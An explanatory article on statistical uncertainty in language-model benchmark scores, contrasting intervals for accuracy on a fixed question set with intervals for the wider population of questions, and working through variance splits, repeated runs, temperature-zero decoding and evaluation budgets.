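# Confidence intervals on benchmark accuracy: uncertainty for a fixed dataset and for the population behind it

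## What does a confidence interval on a benchmark score claim?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The questions may be exam problems, programming tasks or images to label, as long as a grader can mark each answer right or wrong. The model's score is the share of questions it gets right. A confidence interval is a range around the score, such as 70% ± 9 percentage points, that indicates how far the score may be from the accuracy the evaluators want to know.

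But a score can describe the model's accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, or it can estimate the model's accuracy on the much larger population of questions that the benchmark represents. Each accuracy has its own confidence interval. For the same model and answers, the first interval can have zero width while the second spans 18 points.

Most current language models pick their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often ask the model each question several times. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, specifies five attempts at each of 100 tasks about long PDF documents, three at each of 66 tasks at a computer terminal, and only one at each of 3,000 open-ended questions. We call each attempt a run, and write N for the number of questions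 and R for the number of runs per question. The document test has 500 runs but only 100 questions. The success probability of question i, written p_i, is the chance that the model gets that question right on a single run. The model always succeeds on a question with p_i = 1, and would succeed on about six runs in ten if p_i = 0.6.

### Standard error, interval and coverage

Most intervals start from the standard error, the typical distance between the average of a sample and the true average behind it. *Error bars*, a set of notes for a University of Edinburgh machine-learning course, derives it from the variance of an average. If N measurements are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/N, and the standard error is the square root of that, σ/√N. Nobody knows σ exactly, so in practice the standard deviation of the measurements takes its place. Quadrupling the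 number of measurements halves the standard error.

Averages of many measurements roughly follow a bell curve, even when the individual measurements do not (here, each answer is either right or wrong). An average therefore falls within one standard error of the true value about two-thirds of the time and within two standard errors about 95% of the time. The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

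The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. According to *What are confidence intervals?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), if we sample the same population many times and compute an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. Statisticians call that share the procedure's coverage. The target is the quantity the intervals are meant to contain.

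The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often intervals from very many studies would contain the true value if every assumption behind the computation held. It is not the probability that one published interval, such as 61% to 79%, contains the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland et al., 2016) lists that reading among the common mistakes. A single interval either contains the true value or misses it, and putting a probability on it requires a further assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in.

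### What would be repeated?

These many studies are hypothetical, and for a benchmark there are at least three ways to imagine them.

One can imagine running the same model again on the same questions. The score would then vary only because the model's answers are partly random. One can also imagine testing the same model on N new questions that the benchmark's makers collected from the same source. The score would then also vary because some sets of questions suit the model better than others. Or one can imagine training another model with the same method and testing that model instead.

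A standard error from a single test set does not cover variation from retraining. A University of Edinburgh course teaches that it indicates how much one trained model's future performance might differ from the estimate, but not whether the method would work as well if someone trained again. Results can differ between trainings because the data are new or because the method makes random choices. Even code that uses no random numbers often gives different results on identical data, because parallel hardware does not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors. To measure variation between trainings, the course suggests using the standard deviation of performance across several trained models. It also warns that papers do not always make clear which kind of error bar they show.

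The same interval can have 95% coverage under one choice of repetition and coverage well below or above 95% under another.

### Two accuracies

For a claim about one finished model, new runs and new questions are the repetitions that matter, and each goes with its own target.

Fixed-dataset accuracy is the average success probability over the questions actually in the benchmark:

p̄ = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

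Population accuracy is the average success probability over the whole population of questions that the benchmark stands for:

μ = E[p_i], where i is a random draw from that population and E denotes the average over all such draws.

Evaluators use the observed score to estimate both p̄ and μ, which are unknown. A fixed-dataset interval is for p̄ and accounts only for variation between runs, while a population interval is for μ and also accounts for the choice of questions.

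*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) uses two distributions. F_m gives equal weight to the success probability of each question in the benchmark, and its average is p̄. G is the distribution of success probabilities in the population, and its average is μ. Ye distinguishes the two by whether a repeat of the evaluation would use the same questions. If it would, the differences in difficulty between questions are a fixed feature of the benchmark rather than noise. If it would use fresh questions, those differences become a source of error, because the new set might happen to be harder.

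In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply this caveat to their own data from 16 models on 99 programming problems. The spread of success probabilities is "descriptive dispersion" when the benchmark itself is the target, but it measures sampling error when the problems represent a population of tasks. They report results under both interpretations.

### Seventy right out of a hundred

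Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 70 of 100 questions right. Its success probability is 1 on those 70 questions and 0 on the other 30, so p̄ is exactly 0.70. The model scores 70% on every run, so the fixed-dataset interval has zero width and always contains its target, p̄.

Population accuracy is another matter. The model would succeed on some share μ of all the questions that could have been in the benchmark, and the evaluators have seen 100 of them. Another hundred from the same source might have brought a score of 66%, or 75%. For right-or-wrong marks the standard error takes a simple form, √(s(1 − s)/N), where s is the score:

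√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.046

Multiplying this standard error by 1.96 gives 0.09, so the population interval is about 70% ± 9 points, or 61% to 79%. The model is deterministic, so all of that width comes from the choice of questions.

Both intervals are correct, since they describe uncertainty about different quantities. The score on these hundred questions is known exactly, so reporting ± 9 points for it would overstate the uncertainty. Reporting ± 0 for the population would be much worse, because a zero-width interval contains μ only if μ exactly equals the score. A procedure that kept producing such intervals would have coverage near zero.

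Ye uses a similar case, a benchmark on which the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Every repetition on the same problems gives a score of one half. A method designed for randomly drawn problems would still put a wide interval (about ± 10 points for 100 questions) around what Ye describes as "a target with no sampling noise at all". Ye observes that benchmarks whose problems a model nearly always or nearly never solves come close to this extreme.

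The difference between the two readings also matters when ranking models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, with both models answering deterministically. B would lead by two on those questions however many times the test was repeated, but the lead is very weak evidence that B is better at true-or-false questions in general. If a model has an even chance of being right on a randomly drawn question, its number of right answers out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two could easily come from which questions were drawn.

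Now suppose a different model has a 70% chance of success on every question. It also answers each of 100 questions once and happens to get 70 right. The population interval is again 70% ± 9 points, by the same formula. But this time a rerun on the same questions might give 66 or 75, so the fixed-dataset interval is also ± 9 points. Both this model and the one that never varies got 70 questions right and 30 wrong, so we can't tell from these results whether the fixed-dataset interval should be ± 0, ± 9 or something in between. Finding out requires asking the same questions again, which is why Zhou and colleagues count the fixed-dataset interval among the things that can't be estimated from one run per question, although one run is enough to estimate the population interval.

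### How the distinction entered language-model evaluation

Little of the statistics here is new. The Edinburgh notes treat the score on a test set as an estimate of the average over an infinite test set from the same distribution, which is the population reading. But most reports on language models gave no interval. In late 2024 they still usually printed the best score in bold, often without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models was unusual in including even simple confidence intervals.

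Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues develop lm-eval, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, which prints a standard error beside most scores. For some metrics, it divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. For others, it uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws N questions from the benchmark's N, with repeats allowed, and records how much the result varies. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), they explain that the standard error estimates how much the score would vary if someone drew a new set of questions from the same distribution. Variation from retraining with another random seed, from the passage of time or from the wording of the prompt needs a separate calculation.

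Their own results show how much such an interval can leave out. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, the small open model Mistral-7B scored 50.1% ± 2.86 with a prompt that contained only the question, and 72.4% ± 2.56 with a prompt that also listed the answer options by letter. These 95% intervals are calculated correctly, but they describe repetitions with the same prompt, so they don't reflect the 22-point difference between prompts.

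Miller (2024), of the AI company Anthropic, turned the population reading into an explicit framework in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller supposes that the questions in a benchmark are a random draw from a "super-population" of questions, which is "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". The score on question i is then s_i = x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the model's average score on that question over many runs and ε_i is the chance variation in a particular run. For right-or-wrong marks, x_i is p_i. Miller aims to estimate μ, the average over the super-population, because it reflects the model's underlying skill and not just its performance on the particular questions. The paper includes the formula that gives ± 9 points for 70 right out of 100, and Miller advises reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. The super-population is an assumption, and whether it corresponds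 to anything real is a separate question.

In December 2025, Wang called the variation between answers to the same question "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". According to Wang, someone who cares only about a specific set of questions needs to measure only prediction noise, but the questions on most benchmarks matter because they test an underlying ability, so data noise must be included too.

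Official definitions followed in February 2026, when NIST published its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It defines benchmark accuracy as "performance conditioned on a fixed benchmark" and generalized accuracy as "performance on all potential test items similar to those included in the benchmark". These are the same as fixed-dataset accuracy and population accuracy. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, traces the confusion between them to the habit of reporting only the proportion of right answers, which can serve as an estimate of either. NIST lets evaluators choose which accuracy to measure and asks only that they state their choice. The choice can change the result of a comparison, because two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

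## What does running the same questions again remove, and what does it leave?

More runs average out the randomness in a model's answers, but they can't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones. A short calculation separates the two sources and gives the intervals for both the fixed dataset and the population behind it.

### Splitting the variance

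A run on question i scores 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p_i(1 − p_i). This is largest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The average score over R independent runs on the question has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/R.

The benchmark score is the average of N such question averages. Variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N². For a given set of questions, then:

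Var(score | questions) = (1/N²) × Σ p_i(1 − p_i)/R = μ_w/(NR)

The run variance, μ_w, is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the questions. The fixed-dataset interval uses the variance μ_w/(NR).

For the population interval the questions are random too, so the score depends on two random steps: first the draw of the questions, then the model's answers. By the law of total variance, the overall variance is the average variance within a set of questions plus the variance between sets:

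Var(score) = E[Var(score | questions)] + Var(E[score | questions])

The first term is μ_w/(NR) again, with μ_w now averaged over the population. As for the second, the expected score on a given set of questions is p̄, the average of N independently drawn success probabilities. Each of those has variance σ_b², the question variance, so p̄ has variance σ_b²/N. Adding the two terms gives:

Var(score) = σ_b²/N + μ_w/(NR) = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N

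The number of runs, R, divides only μ_w. As R grows, the fixed-dataset variance falls towards zero, while the population variance falls towards σ_b²/N, which only more questions can reduce. Miller (2024) derived this split, and Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) proved the equivalent formula in *Beyond the Singular* for a benchmark whose success probabilities come from an unknown distribution.

Many evaluators use a third formula, which is wrong for both targets. It treats all N × R marks as independent measurements. One answer to one randomly drawn question has variance σ_b² + μ_w by the same law, so the formula gives a pooled variance of (σ_b² + μ_w)/(NR). That would be correct if each mark came from a different randomly drawn question.

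The mistake is easy to make because the pooled formula looks familiar. When each answer is marked right or wrong, σ_b² + μ_w always equals μ(1 − μ), so the formula becomes the usual √(s(1 − s)/n), where n is the number of runs instead of the number of questions.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model makes five runs at each. Its population accuracy is 0.6, with σ_b² = 0.18 and μ_w = 0.06. One population with these values consists of 48% questions that the model always solves, 28% that it never solves and 24% that it solves half the time. The half-widths of the 95% intervals are:

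Population: 1.96 × √((0.18 + 0.06/5)/100) ≈ 0.086

Fixed dataset: 1.96 × √(0.06/500) ≈ 0.021

Pooled: 1.96 × √(0.24/500) ≈ 0.043

At the 95% confidence level, the score is within about 8.6 points of population accuracy and 2.1 points of fixed-dataset accuracy. The pooled interval of ±4.3 points is half the correct width for the population and twice the correct width for the fixed dataset.

Other numbers of runs give these half-widths, in percentage points:

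| Runs per question | Fixed dataset | Population | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 8.3 | 0 |

Increasing the number of runs from one to five takes a point off the population interval. Increasing it from there to a hundred requires another 9,500 answers and takes off about 0.3 points more. With 400 questions instead of 100, still at five runs each, the interval would be ± 4.3.

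With one run per question, the pooled and population intervals are the same. Repeating the questions makes the pooled interval too narrow for the population, and the error grows with every repeat. At 100 runs per question, the population interval is nearly nine times as wide as the pooled one.

### Five hundred runs worth 125

Pooling fails because runs on the same question resemble each other. If a model got a question right once, the question is probably one of those it can do, and it will probably get it right again. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which is the correlation between two runs on the same randomly drawn question:

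ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w)

Two runs on the same question share only its success probability, which has variance σ_b² across questions. In the example, the correlation between two such runs is ρ = 0.18/0.24 = 0.75. It would be 1 if the model always gave the same result on a given question, and 0 if the model had the same chance of success on every question. Pooling the runs would be right only in the second case.

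Dividing the population variance by the pooled variance gives the design effect, the factor by which pooling understates the variance:

Design effect = 1 + (R − 1)ρ

Here it is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4. The interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the interval is too narrow by a factor of 2. The 500 runs carry as much information about the population as one run on each of 500/4 = 125 different questions. Running the same questions more times can't raise that number above N/ρ, or about 133.

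For the fixed dataset, the pooled variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which is also 4 in the example. This factor doesn't depend on R, so the pooled interval in the example stays twice as wide as it should be no matter how many times the model runs.

The same limit applies when a language model grades the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) covers 21 combinations of model and prompt in which a model rated each item ten times. The intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

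### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

In the revised version of their study, Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities on real models. They ran 16 models on the 100 most recent public problems on the programming site LeetCode in March 2026, five times per problem with each of two prompts. The site's own judge marked every program. They excluded one problem because five requests for it returned nothing, which left 99 problems and 15,840 runs.

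For the 14 models with consistent settings, the pooled interval was too narrow for the population by a median factor of 2.05 and too wide for the 99 problems by a median factor of 1.96. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 59.6%, with a 95% interval 4.1 points wide for the fixed dataset, 8.6 points wide when pooled and 18.2 points wide for the population. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744, for which the formula above predicts a population factor of 1.99, close to the measured 2.05.

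They also checked how often each interval contains its target, by simulating 1,000 datasets with the variances they had measured for particular models. With those of Qwen-Plus, a model from Alibaba, the results were:

| Nominal 95% interval | Width (points) | Contains population accuracy | Contains fixed-dataset accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 4.1 | 34.7% | 93.6% |
| Pooled | 8.4 | 66.6% | 100% |
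| Population | 17.3 | 95.6% | 100% |

A reader who takes a pooled interval as a statement about new problems would be wrong one time in three instead of one time in twenty, and about two times in three with the fixed-dataset interval.

The ranking also became less certain when the problems were treated as a sample from a population. Of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, 12 could not be separated at the 95% level, including those among the top three models, which scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%. The three pairs that could be separated each differed by about seven or eight points. The comparison already accounted for all models facing the same problems, so a weak statistical test doesn't explain these results.

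Some of those 12 gaps are real on the 99 problems. Qwen-Plus scored 63.6% and GPT-4.1, just below it, scored 59.6%. Zhou and colleagues' run variances give a fixed-dataset interval of about 4 ± 3 points for the difference, so Qwen-Plus very probably has the higher success rate on these problems. The data don't establish that it would also lead on other similar problems.

"Other problems like them" is less clearly defined than the formula suggests. Zhou and colleagues selected their problems by date rather than drawing them at random from a population, so they call the population interpretation of their data an idealisation.

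A second experiment confirms that the pooled formula can overstate the error from run to run. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent, a model that works through programming tasks with tools, attempted 128 tasks four times each. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. Because so few tasks had mixed results, the standard error from run to run was only 1.01 points, while the pooled formula gives 1.75. If the tasks are independent draws from a population, the same figures imply a standard error of about 3 points for accuracy on that population.

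### The ceiling on repetition

Dividing the population variance at one run by the variance after unlimited runs gives the most that repetition can achieve:

Ceiling = 1 + μ_w/σ_b²

The ceiling is the reciprocal of the intraclass correlation, so it is lower when runs resemble each other more. In the worked example it is 1.33.

Zhou and colleagues found a median ceiling of 1.34, with a range from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited runs would make the median model's population interval narrower than a single run would by 1 − 1/√1.34, or about 14%. The limit is 23% for Gemini 3 Flash and only 2% for Qwen-Turbo. Five runs achieve most of this reduction. Run variation then accounted for a median of 6.4% of the score's variance, and removing all of it would narrow the interval by about another 3%.

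The ceiling is low because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, which left no variation between runs to average out on those problems. The second prompt gave a similar median ceiling, 1.29. On random subsets of 50 problems, the median mostly stayed between 1.25 and 1.44, although the ceilings of individual models varied a good deal more.

Miller works through a case with much more to gain. Suppose success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the benchmark has as many questions the model solves 50% of the time as questions it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Then σ_b² is 1/12 and μ_w is 1/6, and the variance with R runs, relative to a single run, is:

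(1 + 2/R)/3

Compared with a single run, two runs remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five-ninths. More runs can remove at most two-thirds, which would reduce the variance by a factor of 3 and make the interval 42% narrower. On Zhou and colleagues' problems, unlimited repetition would remove only a quarter of the median model's variance.

Real benchmarks cover most of the range between these cases. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test for AI assistants that requires reasoning, web search and other tools. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest, so the corresponding ceilings ranged from about 3.3 down to 1.3. The figure of 1.34 therefore applies only to one benchmark run in one way. Zhou and colleagues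 generated programs at a low temperature (a setting for how random the model's choices are), and they expect a higher ceiling at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty. Their results also cover only Python programs that a model writes in one go.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the intraclass correlation as a measure of an evaluation's reliability, and rate 0.75 or more as good. This is reasonable if reliability means getting the same answer twice, but a high value also means that most of the uncertainty about the population comes from the choice of questions, so more runs will hardly reduce it. The correlation also depends on the questions as much as on the model. If all the questions were equally hard, it would be zero even for a fairly steady model.

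Repeating the questions can reduce the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores proportionally more than the uncertainty in either score alone. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels in the difference, and run-to-run noise, which repetition reduces, makes up a larger share of what remains.

### Thirty questions, fifty runs

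Evaluators repeat questions most on small benchmarks, where single scores vary noticeably from run to run. A common one is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students that had 30 problems in 2025. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on two of Microsoft's reasoning models, found that averages over five runs on this test could differ by 5 to 10 points for the same model. The Phi-4 team therefore ran each model 50 times.

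DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, one of the models they compared with their own, averaged 51.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs. Those two numbers are enough for a rough split. The variance of a single run's score on a fixed set of questions is μ_w/N, so μ_w is about 30 × 0.058², or 0.10. The total, μ(1 − μ), is 0.25, which leaves 0.15 for σ_b². The half-widths of the 95% intervals are then approximately:

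| | One run | Fifty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 11.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Population | 18 points | 14 points |
| Pooled | 18 points | 2.5 points |

Fifty runs give a precise estimate of the model's accuracy on these 30 problems, but its accuracy on problems of this kind could still be anywhere from about 38% to 66%. An evaluator who pooled the 1,500 answers would report an interval more than five times too narrow for this broader accuracy. With so few questions, the usual formula is only approximate. The Phi-4 team also ran models on AIME problems from 1983 to 2025 and found large differences between years, which repeated runs on the 2025 exam alone could not have shown. Most models did substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams.

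*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on a mathematics and coding model, recommends many runs per problem as crucial for a reliable score, especially on small benchmarks. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the standard deviation of the average fell from 1.8 points with 16 runs to 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. These figures follow the fixed-dataset formula and measure reliability for those problems only, although model developers often describe the gain from repetition as reliability in general.

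The same step appears in work with AI agents. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 145 tasks and acknowledges that scores on so few tasks could mislead. As a check, its developers ran every model with eight random seeds and computed intervals from the spread between runs. The intervals were only 2 to 5 points wide, which the paper takes as evidence that the results are stable "despite the limited number of examples". The results are stable on those tasks, but extra seeds don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few of them. One of the intervals runs from 27.6% to 31.0%, or ± 1.7 points, while the same split of the variance gives a population interval of about ± 6 points.

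The paper cites Terminal-Bench, a test of agents at the command line, as a precedent for computing intervals from repeated runs. Wang calls the Terminal-Bench intervals incorrect because they leave out the variation from the choice of questions, and the benchmark has fewer than 100 questions.

Mustahsan and colleagues' paper first recommends the incorrect pooled formula and advises that five or more runs substantially stabilise an estimate. About a page later it gives the correct split, which it uses for its results. GPT-5 scored 44.2% on the hardest level of GAIA, which has 26 questions. After 64 runs of each question, 1,664 in all, the reported interval was still 28.1% to 60.4%. The pooled formula would have given about 42% to 47%.

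Both intervals are narrower on larger benchmarks, but the gap between them remains. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The model Devstral-2, with a simple set of tools, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Ten runs instead of one therefore narrow its fixed-dataset interval from ± 2.2 points to ± 0.7. By the same rough split as before, its population interval narrows from ± 4.2 points to ± 3.7.

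### Setting the temperature to zero

Instead of averaging out run variation, an evaluator could try to prevent it by setting the language model's temperature to zero. The model then always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so in principle it gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise.

Suppose the model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its success probabilities at the normal temperature are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always succeeds on questions where its success probability was above one half and always fails where it was below. The run variance disappears, but the success probabilities are now all 0 or 1, so their variance, which repetition can't remove, triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

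This has to happen whenever the average stays the same. For right-or-wrong marks, the question variance and the run variance always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average, so when one falls the other must rise by the same amount. In Miller's example, a single run has total variance 1/4 at either temperature. At the normal temperature two-thirds of that variance would average out over more runs, but at temperature zero none of it would.

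The average may also move. In Miller's second example, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with an average of 2/3. Rounding them to 0 or 1 raises the average to 3/4, so the evaluator is estimating a different quantity. It also multiplies the question variance by about five. With one run per question, the estimate is slightly more precise than at the normal temperature, but two runs per question at the normal temperature would be more precise still.

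Zhang and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They ran four open models on four benchmarks, once with the most probable token at every step and 50 times per question at a temperature of 0.7. On MuSR, a reasoning test with 756 questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.2% in the deterministic run, with a population standard error of 1.82 points. Over the 50 random runs it averaged 50.9%, with a standard error of 0.98. A single random run would also have had a standard error of about 1.8, so the deterministic setting gave no extra precision for the population, and repeating it could not reduce the error. The 50 runs helped less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 70B's standard error fell only from 0.56 in the deterministic run to 0.45 over the random ones, because the model solved most of the problems either nearly always or nearly never.

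The score itself moved by up to about four points. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on MuSR with deterministic decoding and averaged 29.0% with random sampling. Wang finds a similar tradeoff between run variation and question variation when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variation comes from runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from questions at 0.2, while the total stays about the same.

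On complex tasks, runs at temperature zero still differ. Bjarnason and colleagues found variation in every configuration they ran at that setting, which they attribute to rounding, parallel hardware and the way servers batch requests. For Qwen3-32B with their simplest set of tools, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 points at the recommended temperature to 1.2 at zero. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at the recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero, so an evaluator who chose zero for precision would have underestimated its normal performance by 11 points.

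When the whole answer is one token, the evaluator can remove run variation by using the probability the model assigns to the correct token as p_i. This has the same effect as an unlimited number of runs and doesn't change the model's behaviour. It doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering, and in that case Miller recommends repeated runs.

### How many runs are worth paying for?

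If new questions are freely available and the goal is to estimate accuracy on the population, it is best to run each question once. For a fixed total of N × R runs, the term μ_w/(NR) stays the same however the evaluator divides them, while σ_b²/N falls with every added question. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 total runs and a question variance five times the run variance, using 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than using 10 questions 40 times each. Using 400 questions once each would lower it further.

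But good questions are expensive. Someone has to write them, check the answers and keep them out of training data. Zhou and colleagues include this by giving each new problem a cost c_p and each run a cost c_g, so that a budget B buys N = B/(c_p + R·c_g) problems. Putting this into the population variance gives:

Var(score) = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)(c_p + R·c_g)/B

Multiplied out, the expression has one part that grows with R, σ_b²·c_g·R, and one that shrinks, μ_w·c_p/R. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

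R* = √(μ_w·c_p/(σ_b²·c_g))

In the worked example μ_w is a third of σ_b², so five runs are best if a new question costs 75 times as much as a run. Zhou and colleagues' measurements give a similar answer. Repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and the five runs they chose are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much. The exact number of runs matters little. If problems were ten times more expensive than that, the best number would be about 16, but staying at five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If they were ten times cheaper, using five runs instead of the best number would widen it by 9%. Zhou and colleagues regard the formula as illustrative, because real costs vary between problems and between models.

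A different reason to run each question at least twice is that evaluators can't tell from a single run how much of the variance comes from the runs. Two or three runs are enough to estimate both components of the variance, and from those the fixed-dataset interval and the ceiling, so evaluators can find out early whether more runs would help.

These cost calculations don't apply when the target is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. The number of questions is then fixed by definition, so the only way to narrow the interval is to run them again.

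## Which accuracy should an evaluation aim at: on these questions or on questions like them?

Evaluators have to choose a target before they can decide whether to add runs or questions. Miller and Wang choose population accuracy for most benchmarks, and the argument for this choice starts from how people use scores. A company that picks a model because it scored 80% on a programming benchmark wants it to write the company's own software, not to solve the benchmark's problems. The benchmark's makers could have written other problems that would have served just as well, and the model would have scored somewhat higher or lower on those. So the score may differ from the accuracy the company cares about because of which problems are in the benchmark. An interval that leaves out this source of error is too narrow for the company's purpose.

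The argument fails if nobody wants to use the score to predict anything, or if no other questions could have served in place of these. It also doesn't show how large the error is, and evaluators can trust the usual formula for the error only when the benchmark's makers chose the questions in a way that worked like a random draw.

### Prediction or inventory?

People usually want a prediction. In *Some thoughts on statistical inference*, Deming (1941), a statistician at the US Census Bureau, held that every interpretation of data involves a prediction, except for an inventory, such as a count for tax purposes. He gave the example of a classroom quiz, which teachers set to judge whether pupils are ready for more advanced work or for a job.

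Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) gives a simple test for telling the two apart. If examining the whole collection instead of a sample would answer the question completely, the study is "enumerative"; otherwise it is "analytic". The buyer of a shipload of ore wants to know what that ship contains, and testing all of the ore would answer that question. A farmer choosing between two varieties of wheat cares about future harvests, and even a complete record of last year's harvest would leave some doubt.

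For a benchmark, examining everything means running every question enough times to know fixed-dataset accuracy exactly. If the evaluators would then have nothing left to find out, fixed-dataset accuracy is the right target.

Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are published, so a learner only needs to know the answers to those questions. Wang also mentions a list of important open problems, such as whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). Someone who wants that question answered can't use the answer to a similar one instead. But if the same person cites a solution as evidence that the model is good at mathematics, the target is again a population of problems.

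Software developers keep regression suites, which are tests they rerun after every change to check that nothing has stopped working. Each test covers a particular feature or an earlier bug, so the developers care about these tests and not about others like them. They still need the fixed-dataset interval, because a fall from 98 passes to 96 could be chance if the model's answers vary between runs.

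Ye adds the case of auditing a fixed collection, such as a bank of exam questions or a corpus of texts. Suppose an archive uses a model to transcribe its 20,000 letters and wants to know how many of the transcripts contain mistakes. Checking every transcript would give the exact number. Even variation between runs adds no uncertainty, because the archive will use the transcripts it has rather than those from another run.

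Ye also lists comparing two models on the same problems as a use of the fixed target, but the right target depends on the reason for the comparison. Researchers compare models on one benchmark to study whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a language model can solve, and Ye gives that question as an example of a population question.

### A complete census can still be a sample

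A benchmark might contain every bug that users of a program reported last year, and it seems odd to call such a complete collection a sample. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, considered the same question for the census. By law, a census has to count the population as it was on a given date, and for that purpose it must be complete. But they regarded it as only a sample when it is used for scientific generalisations and decisions, because the data come from the past and the inferences concern the future.

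Deming gave the reason in the companion paper of the same year. Births, deaths and migrations depend on chance as well as on lasting social and economic causes, so even a perfect census "describes only one of the many possible populations" that could have resulted. Likewise, a factory's entire output last month is a sample of what the same machines could have made, and last year's bug reports would have been different if users had tried other things. Someone who wants to know how many of those bugs a model can fix should use the fixed target, but for predicting how many of next year's bugs it will fix, even a complete list of last year's is a sample.

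The unseen population behind such a list is a superpopulation, like the one Miller assumes for benchmarks, and statisticians have long disagreed about how to draw conclusions about one. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review on Statistics Canada's website, early work on random sampling dealt mainly with totals and averages for real populations, although social scientists used the same surveys from the beginning to answer broader questions. In the 1960s and 1970s, Brewer and Royall developed methods that rely on an assumed model of the superpopulation. Hansen, Madow and Tepping pointed out in 1983 that these methods can give poor estimates even in large samples if the model is wrong. A compromise now common in survey software uses a model to make estimates more precise but relies on random selection of the sample to keep them valid, and most benchmark evaluators don't have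 a randomly selected sample.

### Nobody drew the questions at random

Benchmark makers pick their questions, and may look for ones that current models often get wrong, throw out ambiguous ones and balance the topics. They could not have drawn them at random from all suitable questions, because no list of those exists. It is therefore fair to object that population accuracy is an average over an imaginary set of questions.

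Economists face the same objection when they have data on all 50 US states. In *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017; journal version 2020), Abadie, Athey and colleagues point out that such data give the exact difference in average earnings between, say, coastal and landlocked states, so its standard error should be zero. Researchers usually report the ordinary standard error anyway, which makes sense only if the 50 states are a random draw from some larger population of states. Abadie and colleagues object that this lets the method determine the target. They would rather researchers first decide what they want to know and then choose a method that fits.

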